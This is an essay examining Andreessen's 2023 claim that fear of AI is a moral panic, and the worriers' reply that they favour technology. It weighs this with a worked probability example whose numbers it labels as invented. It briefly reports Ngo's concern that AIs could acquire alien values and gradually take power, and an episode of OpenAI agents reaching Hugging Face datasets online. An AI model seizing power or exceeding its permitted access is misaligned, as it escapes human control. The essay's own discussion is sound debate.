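# Are people who fear advanced AI against technology? Andreessen's moral-panic charge and the reply to it

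## June 2023: Andreessen calls the fear of AI a moral panic

On 6 June 2023, the American technology investor Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay defending artificial intelligence. He described the widespread fear of AI as a moral panic, meaning public alarm out of proportion to its object, which he thought every important new technology provokes. He mainly meant people who think advanced AI poses an existential risk, that is, a risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Critics call these people "doomers"; a less loaded name is "AI risk worriers". Many of them replied that they favour technology in general, so their fear can't come from disliking it. This dispute is about the worriers' motives, and resolving it would not settle whether AI is dangerous.

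As a student, Andreessen helped create Mosaic, an early web browser. He then co-founded the browser company Netscape, and now runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) with his co-founder. He was also known as an essayist, mostly for "Why Software Is Eating the World" (2011). His firm had invested heavily in AI. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*, described AI as core to many of the startups he backs, and a16z had led the chatbot company Character.AI's funding round in March, according to SiliconANGLE's *Character.AI personalized chatbot service raises $150M at $1B valuation* (2023). The firm's stake in AI has since grown. The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza* covers the sale of just two of its AI startups.

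The essay followed a spring of public warnings about AI. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. By early May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories said they did not want a pause on AI development in general. In a footnote they listed things that society had already held back from, including human cloning and gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them.

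Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of AI for about two decades, thought this was far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay for TIME that month, he wanted governments to shut down every large training run in the world and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He also asked allied nuclear powers to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if stopping such runs required it.

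A one-sentence statement published on 30 May made the most news. Its signatories ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the field's most cited scientists, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

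Andreessen's essay followed a week later. By then, Altman had urged a Senate subcommittee to regulate AI, in May, and the European Union was considering a draft AI Act (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, Andreessen told the analyst Ben Thompson that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels and that he could not let it continue.

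### From electric lighting to AI

Andreessen begins by arguing that intelligence improves almost every outcome in life and that AI will supply much more of it. He concludes that building AI is a moral obligation, then asks why so many people fear it.

Andreessen argues that every technology that matters has set off a moral panic, which he defines as a social contagion that convinces people the new technology will destroy the world, society, or both. He names electric lighting, cars, radio and the Internet as examples. As evidence, he cites Pessimists Archive, a project that documents old alarms about technology. He adds that AI has set off such a panic before, and links to the archive's piece on the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

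The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, in notes on Andreessen's essay, asked whether anyone has ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a technology, and if so, where those people are in the archive. The question is fair, because a collection of false alarms shows that some warnings are wrong, but it can't show what share are wrong when nobody has counted the correct ones.

Andreessen concedes that many new technologies, often the same ones that did enormous good, have led to bad outcomes, and so the existence of a panic doesn't mean "there is nothing to be concerned about". But he then takes back much of this concession. He writes that a panic is irrational "by its very nature" and that it inflates what may be a legitimate concern into hysteria, which makes serious problems harder to confront. On that definition, nobody can tell a panic from justified alarm by people's behavior alone, because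 one first has to know how large the danger is. Andreessen announces a "full-blown moral panic" before he examines any danger.

Andreessen also argues that some supporters of AI regulation would profit from it. He uses the economists' term for the coalitions that form behind new regulation, "Baptists and Bootleggers", which comes from the two groups that gained what they wanted from Prohibition. Baptists are sincere reformers, and Andreessen says those in AI "really mean it". Bootleggers want to make money, and he identifies those in AI as chief executives who would earn more if the government licensed a few approved companies and shut out startups and open-source competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" and which, he says, left the same banks much larger.

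Andreessen says that Bootleggers use the Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are right. His argument therefore gives a reason to distrust AI regulation whether or not the extinction risk is real. It becomes an argument about the people who fear AI only when he adds that "some of the apparent Baptists" are Bootleggers too, because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to attack AI. Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen offers as support and found a Stanford project whose researchers reported many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern.

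### The category error and the three motives

Andreessen then promises to address the arguments on their merits and goes through five risks. He rejects the claims that AI will cause human extinction, social harm through what it writes, mass unemployment or crippling inequality. He accepts that AI will help bad people do bad things. He fears Chinese dominance of AI more than any of these five risks.

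Andreessen argues that the fear of extinction from AI rests on "a profound category error", a mistake about what kind of thing AI is. Animals fight to survive because evolution bred them to, he says, but AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. In the Stratechery interview he added that evolution works through conflict and has wired people for combat, whereas a machine contains only what its designers put there.

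He also criticized a standard thought experiment, in which a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips converts the whole world into them. Andreessen said that anything clever enough to do that would be too clever to care only about paperclips. Thompson, who mostly agrees with him, pointed out that Andreessen also separates intelligence from goals, because he expects very intelligent machines with no will of their own. I don't think Andreessen had much of an answer to this.

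Andreessen compared the worriers' theory to the Marxist idea of false consciousness and pointed out that existing chatbots already argue well about morality. Neither reply addresses Thompson's point, because a system can discuss morality well without wanting anything.

The claim about believers begins as a complaint about method. Andreessen calls the worriers' position unscientific: he asks what testable hypothesis they have, and what would falsify it. Thompson put the same question to him, and he said he would change his mind if an AI "wakes up one day and starts to do incredibly devious things" of its own accord. His half-joking example was an AI that hired a hitman to kill him. Because the worriers' position is so unscientific and so extreme, he writes, he will do something he would normally not do and question their motives. He offers three:

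- Some worriers confess guilt in order to claim credit. Andreessen borrows this from John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's remorse over the atomic bomb, and applies it to people who warn about AI while building or funding it.
- Some worriers earn their living by worrying. AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers now form a profession, and "they are paid to be doomers".
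- Some worriers belong to a cult. Andreessen places "AI risk" among California's many cults and in the older Western tradition of millenarianism, the expectation of a sudden transformation of the world. He mentions its wealthy donors, who until recently included the disgraced cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried.

These charges fit different people. The remark about Oppenheimer partly fits Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who signed a statement about extinction and kept building AI, but it doesn't fit worriers who have never built an AI system. Pay does not explain Hinton's warnings well, since he had just left a job at Google. The charge of cult membership can be applied most broadly, and Andreessen supports it mainly by quoting Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism with references to AI inserted in brackets.

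Andreessen has had his own behavior explained this way. He told Thompson that his firm put up signs against handshakes early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and that news outlets called the precaution xenophobic. By his account, these critics attributed a motive to him and were wrong about the virus.

### Dislike of technology, and the word "Luddite"

None of the three motives is dislike of technology. Andreessen implies that explanation earlier, in his history of panics. If fear of AI belongs with past fears of electric lighting and radio, then the newness of the technology should be enough to explain it, without anything particular to AI. He comes closest to saying this in a passage on Prometheus, *Frankenstein* and the Terminator films, where he calls the fear that our technology will rise up and destroy us "deeply coded into our culture". In the interview he added that people who applied the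 precautionary principle, the rule that an activity should wait until someone shows it to be safe, would have given up fire and the wheel. He returned to that theme later in the year in his Techno-Optimist Manifesto.

The series can be read in two ways. People who worry about AI may dislike new technology in general, and would have feared the radio too. Or each major new technology may set off a new fear in society, affecting different people each time. Andreessen's word "contagion" fits the second reading better, but the worriers mostly answered the first, by pointing to other technologies they support.

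"Luddite", the usual word for someone averse to technology, comes from the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Andreessen did not use it in the prose of his essay. He linked to Wikipedia's article on the Luddites, but in the passage about unemployment and the mechanical loom, far from his discussion of extinction. It was a reporter who used the word, in SiliconANGLE's *Actually, AI will save the world, not destroy it* (2023), published the same day, writing that Andreessen believes "the Luddites come out of the woodwork" with every new technology. This is a paraphrase, but it runs straight into a real quotation about moral panic, so a hurried reader could take both for Andreessen's words. Guzman, writing for Fortune that day, kept to "moral panic".

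### Cohen's model and the inverted panic

Sociologists had a theory of moral panics well before Andreessen used the phrase. The classic account is Stanley Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), about the British reaction to two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, summarise the sequence. The mass media exaggerate a minor incident. Politicians and other public figures, or "moral entrepreneurs", condemn the behaviour as a threat to society's values. Accredited experts offer diagnoses and remedies, and institutions respond with punishment, surveillance or new laws that often outlast the panic. Blaming a "folk devil", typically a marginal group, draws attention away from the failures that had made people anxious.

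Andreessen's version leaves out much of Cohen's. He keeps the disproportion, and his worry about regulations that entrench themselves fits Cohen's account. But he treats panic as a contagion that simply spreads, whereas for Cohen, editors, politicians and experts each help to create it. A panic about electric lighting also has no obvious folk devil. The closest equivalent in Andreessen's essay is the AI engineers, whom he says the doomers paint as "reckless villains", but well-paid engineers are hardly a marginal group.

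Luccioni and LaCroix, writing in November 2026, agree that the alarm about AI resembles a moral panic, but they find two differences from Cohen's model. First, Cohen's moral entrepreneurs stood outside the thing they condemned, while the main people warning of catastrophe from AI are the chief executives, chief scientists and major investors of the companies that make it. Second, the folk devil is an imaginary, hugely capable version of a commercial product, not a group of people. They call this an inversion and think it benefits the companies, because a company that warns its product could end civilisation is also advertising how powerful the product is.

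Luccioni and LaCroix say that licensing and costly compliance rules may favour the established laboratories over small developers and open-source projects, which is almost the whole of Andreessen's Bootlegger argument. But their politics are nearly the opposite of his. Andreessen objects that panic will slow AI down, while they object that it distracts people from harms they consider real already, such as strained power grids, water depletion and the exploitation of workers. They want governments to enforce existing law against AI companies. When OpenAI's agents got onto the Internet in July 2026 and reached datasets on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Luccioni and LaCroix saw a corporate security failure that talk of "rogue" AI helped to excuse. Someone who fears AI would see the same episode as close to the devious behaviour that Andreessen said would change his mind.

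Luccioni and LaCroix's claim that industry leaders are the "primary proponents" of these warnings is at best half right for the spring of 2023. It fits the extinction statement of May, which the heads of three leading laboratories signed, but it fits the March letter badly. A few people from AI companies signed that letter, including the head of Stability AI, but many of the prominent signatories were professors. The signatories wanted the laboratories to stop training their most powerful models, which is hard to read as advertising. Yudkowsky wanted the big computing clusters switched off altogether. Luccioni and LaCroix offer headlines and examples rather than a count of who has issued the warnings, so their claim remains an impression.

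## Summer 2023: the worriers answer that they favour technology

The worriers replied to Andreessen that a general dislike of technology can't explain their fear of AI. If it did, they would also fear nuclear power, genetic engineering and economic growth, but they champion all three.

The middle step is a factual claim about particular people, so anyone can check it against their writing. Some of them made the claim within weeks of Andreessen's essay, and others made it in the autumn, after he published his Techno-Optimist Manifesto.

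### Mowshowitz, Patel and the forums

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes regular surveys of AI news, answered Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen together, because Cowen had just written against the extinction statement. Mowshowitz considered both men highly intelligent and well-meaning, and was baffled that their arguments were so poor. He guessed that they thought politics had a single dial for progress, so that any talk of AI's dangers would slow progress in every field.

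He then said that if someone gave him such a dial, he would "crank that sucker as high as it can go", even though it would speed up AI too and he thought the danger of extinction very real. This was partly because he expected people in a prosperous society to have more room to think and to make better decisions about AI. He also thought that people who saw progress everywhere else would feel less need to defend AI regardless of the danger.

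Mowshowitz said that, if forced to choose, he would take faster progress in AI along with faster progress in everything else. Someone who disliked technology would be unlikely to choose that. To answer the charge, he needed only to say that he likes technology other than AI.

He would rather have several dials. He wants people to build houses where others want to live, put up solar panels and ship goods between American ports, but to show restraint over gain-of-function research, chemical weapons and "the Torment Nexus". That last term, which presumably covers AI, comes from an internet joke about a company that builds the thing a novelist had warned against.

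The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a more direct rebuttal. He began by agreeing with Andreessen that people exaggerate the risks of AI misinformation and inequality, that regulation often does more harm than good, that it would be bad if China pulled ahead in AI, and that technological progress has made life enormously better. He disagreed about whether people can keep control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

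Andreessen had written that AI doesn't want to kill anyone. Patel replied that the scientists who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant didn't want a meltdown either, and that the biologists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology didn't want to release a pandemic. The second example assumes that Covid-19 came from the laboratory, which is still in dispute. Both examples come from fields that worriers often say they support, nuclear power and biotechnology, but someone can consistently want more reactors and still treat Chernobyl as a warning.

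Many of Andreessen's other critics didn't reply that the worriers favour technology. For example, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and includes many people worried about AI risk, asked for responses to the essay, expecting its arguments to spread. The user complained of Andreessen's insults and of his assumption that a machine without intentions can't be dangerous. One respondent thought that Andreessen had overstated the benefits of AI, that others had overstated the risks, and that the "techno-utopian dream" would never entirely come true. Another objected that Andreessen had grouped AI with technologies that turned out to be safe.

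The readers who commented on Mowshowitz's essay were divided too. One called it "wildly specious" to compare opponents of superhuman AI with Luddites, because superhuman AI was meant to make human labour worthless, while earlier inventions had left it valuable. Another, who had been reading about the original Luddites, didn't much mind the comparison and rather sympathised with them as workers angry at how factory owners used the machines. According to *The technology bucket error* (2023), the AI safety debate was by then dividing partly over attitudes to technology in general.

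### Ngo and Buterin make an exception

The fullest versions of the reply came after the manifesto, from two people who agreed with most of it.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that techno-optimism had been "fundamentally correct" for almost all of human history. He thinks people still badly underrate what technology and free markets have done for them. Like Andreessen, he complains about delay. The RTS,S malaria vaccine spent 23 years in clinical trials, and Ngo blames six of those years on precautions the World Health Organization required after other regulators had approved the vaccine. He is also impatient for gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population and could wipe out disease-carrying mosquitoes.

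Ngo then describes three "cracks" in this optimism. Technology has made wars more destructive. It has allowed exploitation on a larger scale, as in factory farming today. It has also left the world more exposed to reckless or malicious people, above all those who can engineer a pathogen. Ngo writes that if these were the main problems, he would still be a techno-optimist, and would expect any remedy that undermined techno-optimism to do more harm than the problems themselves.

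AI changes Ngo's mind. He thinks technology has improved the world because humans, who tend to push the world towards what they value, decided what to use it for, but AI systems that make their own decisions will push it towards whatever those systems value. He thinks AIs will most likely serve people as teachers and mentors. But he considers it possible that they will develop alien values and slowly take power, and humanity has no "reset button" if it loses control.

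Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, answered the manifesto at the end of November in "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) put at 10,000 words. He starts with a chart of life expectancy over the past century. The world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward are visible on it, but the overall rise is much larger. He concludes that delaying technology by even a decade does great harm. Arguments for slowing it down make him "very uneasy", and he thinks slowing even one sector is risky because the sectors depend on one another.

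He makes his exception for AI "with a heavy heart". He says people who dismiss the fear of AI put AI in the same class as the printing press, the telephone and contraception, and he agrees that the pessimists about those things were wrong on balance. He puts AI in a much smaller class, with the rise of humans over other primates, because he sees it as a new kind of mind that could overtake ours. His answer, which he calls "d/acc", is mostly to speed up the technologies that protect people from the dangerous ones. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential.

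Buterin is a mild worrier. He calls the extinction argument a speculative hypothesis and asks his readers to worry about it "at least a little bit". He thanks people from both camps for their comments, including Nate Soares, who later argued in a book with Yudkowsky that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm.

### Nuclear power, biotechnology and growth

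The plainest statement on nuclear power comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, who say they "publicly champion" it in *Are you anti-technology?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the same sentence they also name cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later), technology to raise human intelligence, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or a drug.

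Yudkowsky and Soares wrote this two years after Andreessen's essay, on a page meant to deny that they are against technology, so they would naturally pick their best examples. Their claim is more believable because they also take positions they didn't need to take to sound reasonable about AI. They say they would let customers who understand the dangers risk their own lives on a "mad invention". They would even applaud some technologies that hurt bystanders, and their example is the coal smoke of industrial London, which they say caused a great deal of lung cancer while helping to raise everyone's standard of living. They expect many of their readers to dislike these positions.

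In his policy newsletter, Slow Boring, Matthew Yglesias argues that Western societies took a bad turn in the 1970s, when activists got regulators to burden nuclear power so heavily that it no longer made economic sense. He says many leaders of that movement opposed economic growth itself. If he is right, Andreessen's explanation fits them rather well, because they fought one technology out of dislike for where technology in general was going. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, support nuclear power. Yglesias also thinks some techno-optimists make sweeping claims that don't survive scrutiny.

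Support for biotechnology is broader, because several worriers came to it separately and with their own complaints. Ngo wants vaccines and gene drives sooner. Buterin thinks the US Food and Drug Administration is far too willing to delay or block new drugs. He also accuses bioethicists of treating 20 deaths in a failed experiment as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths from a delayed treatment as a statistic. He hopes biology will advance over the next 75 years as computers did over the last 75, which could bring an end to ageing within reach. Together with the challenge trials and intelligence enhancement that Yudkowsky and Soares favour, these views put the worriers well outside ordinary opinion on medicine, because they accept more risk and want fewer rules.

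Some of this comes from transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to extend human life and abilities far beyond their present limits. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, two of the people who did most to spread the fear of AI, both came out of that movement. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, notes how much Yudkowsky and Andreessen have in common as a result. Both expect the future to become very strange very soon, think there is nothing unique about human minds, and believe that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about nearly everything that matters to them but share assumptions that would astonish a medieval peasant.

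Yudkowsky and Soares say that industrialisation left the world better off, and they generally credit science and progress for the improvement. Mowshowitz proposed something like a treaty, in which the worriers would argue harder for progress in housing, transport, energy, immigration, medicine and science, and for the everyday uses of AI, if the enthusiasts also gave those fields more of their attention. He added that he was already trying to do his part.

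All of these are statements, and making a statement takes less effort than donating or campaigning. A bare disclaimer takes even less. In the NonZero Newsletter, Robert Wright calls himself "pretty pro-technology" while attacking Andreessen's view of jobs and outsourcing, but almost any critic of a technology could say the same. Ngo's statement about six years of vaccine delay and Buterin's criticism of the FDA are better evidence, because each man takes an unpopular or at least specific position on something other than AI.

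### Where "everywhere else" goes too far

Many of the worriers are also concerned about technologies other than AI, so the stronger reply that people sometimes give, that the worriers favour technology everywhere except in AI, isn't true of them. Mowshowitz names gain-of-function research and chemical weapons as things to restrain. Ngo calls gain-of-function research the most prominent case of technology making the world more vulnerable, and thinks that scientists with Chinese and American funding probably caused a pandemic with it. The pause letter's footnote had named the same research. Buterin also has doubts about military technology, because enthusiasm for it seems to him to assume that the strongest power will always be on the right side.

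The same person can support some uses of biotechnology and fear others, so the division isn't between AI and all other technology. Ngo, for example, wants a malaria vaccine approved faster and wants more protection against people who engineer viruses.

If Anyone Builds It offers a principle that would put the line there. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between gambling with your own life, your customers' lives, the lives of bystanders, and the whole human species. They allow the first two if the people involved understand the risk, and sometimes even the third. They use the principle only to explain why AI is different, but an engineered pandemic could also reach people who never agreed to the experiment, and in the worst case a very large share of humanity. A person who sorted technologies by their worst outcome would be relaxed about nuclear reactors and new drugs, worried about some pathogens,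 and more worried still about superhuman AI, which is roughly the pattern in what these people have written. Their views fit less well with a dislike of whatever seems new or unnatural, since that would probably rule out cryonics.

A draft answer for a public FAQ on AI safety makes the reply more carefully. It says that AI safety advocates often support "beneficial, well-understood technologies", such as nuclear power, vaccines, self-driving systems and many present uses of AI, but want strong safeguards or limits in unusually dangerous areas, such as gain-of-function research, some effects of current AI and the highly capable AI of the future. The draft also compares the worriers to people who care about bridge safety, whose ideal world still has bridges.

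This is more accurate than "everywhere else", but the qualifier "well-understood" is a concession, because no technology is well understood when it is new. A rule that favours only what people already understand would have counted against nuclear power in 1950, and against vaccines before that. Andreessen would recognise the precautionary principle in it. Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger case by relying mainly on how many people a mistake could kill, though they also say the field's immaturity makes the gamble worse.

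The draft also claims that AI safety advocates are "broadly more 'pro-technology' than the average person", but it gives no survey to support this. The claim may well be right, given how many of them came from transhumanism or work in technology, but the evidence consists of prominent individuals, who are not a random sample of those who fear AI. Buterin ran polls that autumn asking whether people would rather see a dangerous technology monopolised or delayed by ten years, and large majorities chose delay. The polls don't show how many of those people feared AI, or what they thought of nuclear power.

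The movement for a pause is probably more mixed in its views on technology than its best-known writers are. In a note on the FAQ draft, one contributor concedes that some people in PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt development of the most powerful systems, like the anti-technology mood, and explains that its founders wanted as broad a coalition as possible. But opposing technology is not PauseAI's aim, so the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is right to separate it and the similar group Stop AI from Anti-Tech Revolution, which wants to dismantle the technological system altogether.

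The philosopher Émile Torres is a clear exception among the worriers. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and has called on humanity "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan reports that Torres also wants economic growth to end and thinks technology is far more likely to cause human extinction than to prevent it. Brennan allows that Torres may be overstating their own view, but defends growth by pointing out that only half of all children lived to 15 through most of history, while 96 per cent do now.

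Torres is also one of the fiercest critics of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the effective altruists, and objects to much of the transhumanist future that they and Andreessen look forward to. The reply that AI worriers favour technology is true of Yudkowsky, Soares, Mowshowitz, Ngo and Buterin, who have all defended technologies that frighten other people, but not of Torres, whose opposition to AI is part of a wider opposition to technological progress.

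## What the reply proves and what it leaves open

Andreessen's history of panics contains a debunking argument, which discredits a belief by explaining how people came to hold it rather than by showing that it is false. If people fear whatever is new, they would fear AI whether or not it was dangerous, so their fear isn't evidence that AI is dangerous.

The worriers' reply weakens the claim that they fear AI because they dislike technology. Someone who wants more reactors, quicker drug approvals and faster growth probably has some other reason for the fear. But the reply doesn't show whether the fear is justified, because it contains no information about AI. People can be right or wrong about AI whatever they think of other inventions.

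A reader who can follow the case for AI risk can judge it directly and ignore where it came from. Most people don't have the time, so they rely partly on the fact that serious people are alarmed. Debunking matters most to them, because they need to know whether that alarm is a response to AI or a habit of fearing new technology.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an observer considers three explanations for why a person fears AI. The numbers here are invented. The observer starts by giving a 60% chance to dislike of technology in general, 20% to reasons specific to AI, and 20% to group loyalty, status or pay. The observer then learns that the person supports nuclear power, biotechnology and economic growth. Say someone who dislikes technology would have a 10% chance of supporting all three, and anyone else a 50% chance.

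To update, the observer multiplies each starting probability by the corresponding chance of that support. The products add up to 0.26, so the observer divides each by 0.26 to get the new probabilities.

| Explanation of the fear | Before | Chance of the support | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of technology | 60% | 0.1 | 0.06 | 23% |
| Reasons specific to AI | 20% | 0.5 | 0.10 | 38% |
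| Group loyalty, status or pay | 20% | 0.5 | 0.10 | 38% |

The reply moves dislike of technology from the most likely explanation to the least likely. Reasons specific to AI started out exactly as likely as group loyalty, status or pay, and they still are. Both explanations became more likely only because dislike of technology became less likely. Andreessen's charges about cults and salaries fall under group loyalty, status or pay, so the reply gives no reason to prefer the worriers' own account of themselves to his.

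The result depends on the invented numbers, and two of them are open to challenge. Nuclear power is about seventy years old, so someone who dislikes new technology can still be comfortable with it. If people who dislike technology had a 30% chance of supporting nuclear power, biotechnology and growth, the probability that dislike of technology explains the fear of AI would fall only to 47%. Support for gene drives or cryonics is better evidence, because most people still find them strange. Support for nuclear power, biotechnology and growth also doesn't count as three separate pieces of evidence, since people who like one tend to like the others.

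The 50% for group loyalty may be too low, which would be worse for the worriers. Many of the best-known worriers come from a small circle where enthusiasm for reactors, cryonics and human enhancement is normal, and a loyal member would pick up those opinions along with the fear of AI. If the figure were 80%, the final probability would be 50% for group loyalty, status or pay and 31% for reasons specific to AI. But people who had read the same arguments and found them convincing would also end up with similar opinions.

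The example also treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, but real people can have good reasons for a view and also earn a salary from it. It barely addresses the other reading of Andreessen's history, on which each new technology frightens a different set of people. Someone who likes reactors could still come to fear AI because of friends or the news.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that academics, politicians, philanthropists and others without a technology executive's possible self-interest also signed the extinction statement. This is evidence against the idea that the warnings are a business strategy, but it is weaker evidence against Andreessen's charge about salaries, because he also aims that charge at universities and think tanks. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which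 published the pause letter, so Andreessen would presumably discount the paper as well.

### "Everyone thinks this time is different"

Someone who likes technology but fears AI still has to argue that AI is an exception. People in earlier panics presumably thought the same about the technology that frightened them, and they were often wrong. Approving of nuclear power doesn't answer this objection.

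Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, had heard the charge from people close to her camp, one of whom made it "with a pitying smile". She answered it in July 2023 in *The technology bucket error*. A bucket error is treating several separate things as one. Anna Salamon, who coined the term, gave the example of a girl who bursts into tears after misspelling a word because she thinks anyone who misspells words can't be a writer.

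Elmore thinks people make the same mistake with "technology". The word covers ploughs, controlled fire, computer viruses, glucose monitors and butterfly hair clips, and she sees no useful trend in whether such different things are good or bad. It also covers nuclear bombs and chemical weapons, which governments have banned or restricted, apparently without holding the world back. Elmore complains that enthusiasts leave these weapons out when they list the inventions that proved the Luddites wrong.

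Her point is about reference classes, the groups of past cases from which people predict a new one. AI is a technology, but she thinks "weapon" would be just as accurate, or "alien mind" once AI becomes generally intelligent, and each label suggests a different forecast. She also answers people who say that the world has never ended before. It has ended for most species, she says, and if it had ended for humans, nobody would be here to look back on it.

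Matthew Yglesias made a similar argument in Slow Boring after Andreessen published his manifesto. He describes a "Techno-Optimist's Fallacy", in which people move from the true claim that technological progress has been very good overall to the conclusion that each new technology is good. His counterexamples include fentanyl, crack and tactical nuclear weapons. He also thinks it's good that people learned to dry herbs and make matches, but not so good that someone invented the cigarette.

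One of Yglesias's readers replied that techno-optimists don't think every technology is good; they just don't trust activists and officials to decide which ones to allow. This position is more sensible than the one Yglesias attacks, but it is about who should have the power to restrict AI, and it would be a reason to resist regulation even if the danger were real.

Elmore is right that the record of technology in general can't settle the question about AI, but the classes she suggests, such as weapons and alien minds, also have problems. People design weapons to do harm, and hardly anyone designs a chatbot for that. Calling AI an alien mind assumes much of what Andreessen denies, and there are no past encounters with alien minds to count, unless one includes the rise of humans over other primates. Narrowing the class removes cases of doubtful relevance but leaves very few to count. Elmore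 prefers to rely less on classes and to think directly about how a more intelligent entity could hurt people and whether it would. That seems the best course, though it requires the worriers to make a convincing case about AI itself.

### What the commenters answered

When Elmore reposted *The technology bucket error* on the Effective Altruism Forum that September, Matthew Barnett mostly agreed with her but defended a general presumption in favour of technology. He compared it to the rule that lying is bad. He doesn't think every lie is bad, but he uses the rule as a reminder that he needs strong evidence before making an exception. Such a presumption is reasonable as long as evidence can override it, and it puts the burden of proof on people who fear AI.

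Barnett also suspected that many people, perhaps most, are biased against new technologies while happily using what was new a decade ago, and that this bias affects how they see AI. This charge is milder than Andreessen's and harder to answer, because someone with serious reasons for fearing AI could still give them slightly too much weight.

Elmore asked why Barnett didn't already see AI as an exception. Barnett said that AI could make people extremely wealthy and cure ageing and disease, and that he hadn't seen a good argument for expecting catastrophe under normal business incentives. Julian Hazell replied that catastrophe doesn't have to be the likely outcome. If there were a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of a wonderful future, AI would fit the rule that technology is generally good, but 10% could still be far too high because the stakes are so large and changing course would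 be so difficult.

Barnett agreed that the risk was "way too high" and said he supported safety research and careful regulation. He objected only to calling AI an exception to the rule, since in the most probable case it might be the best technology ever. So he and Hazell hardly disagreed about what to do. Hazell argues that AI differs from other technologies in how bad and how permanent its worst outcome would be. This is a better answer to "this time is different" than a prediction of doom, because someone who worries about AI can still accept that most new technologies turn out well, and even that AI probably will.

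Another commenter, who strongly agreed with Elmore, called supporting technology with an exception for AI "fairly idiosyncratic", because it doesn't match any standard ideology. That may be part of why critics keep mistaking people who fear AI for opponents of technology.

### Recombinant DNA

Enthusiasts for a technology have feared it before and overestimated the danger. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, one of the pioneers, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He shelved the plan after colleagues objected. In 1974 he and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments.

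In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA work under safety precautions that matched the estimated risk, and to keep putting off the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the next year and began relaxing them within a few years, as the feared hazards did not appear. By 1982 companies were selling human insulin made by genetically engineered bacteria.

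Nobody could sensibly have called these scientists Luddites. They had helped invent the technology, wanted to use it, and worried for reasons specific to it. The danger still turned out to be much smaller than they had feared, and James Watson soon regretted signing the 1974 letter. Berg could have answered his critics with a sincere list of other technologies he liked, but it would have had no bearing on whether the experiments were safe.

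People who worry about AI can draw a more favourable lesson, because the voluntary pause lasted only about seven months. Biologists then did the experiments under containment and found that they had been too careful. People can learn this way only if mistakes stay small enough to correct. Much of the dispute is about whether that holds for advanced AI, and the history of recombinant DNA can't settle it.

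### What people argue about when they argue about AI

If bad motives explained the fear of AI as well as Andreessen suggests, one might expect other critics to mention them often. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides a rough check. First released in December 2025, the study now covers nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which interviews many people from technology and science. Koçak, Puranam and Truong used several language models to extract each guest's arguments about AI and sort the premises into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

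For existential risk, the researchers compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones by other guests, which gave 9,182 pairs. The conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of them. The researchers then looked for "root" disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement. These were mostly about how AI works and what will happen. On average, about 40% of the roots in a pair concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and 11% values.

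Guests rarely explained the fear of AI by status or religion. The researchers found 19 optimistic arguments about whether precaution is premature. In one, a guest put the fear down to status anxiety among prominent men in science who are used to being the smartest people around. In another, a guest compared talk of doom to a new religion because its proponents make up mechanisms without evidence. Two more guests blamed culture, including a century of robot fiction. By contrast, ten guests argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence.

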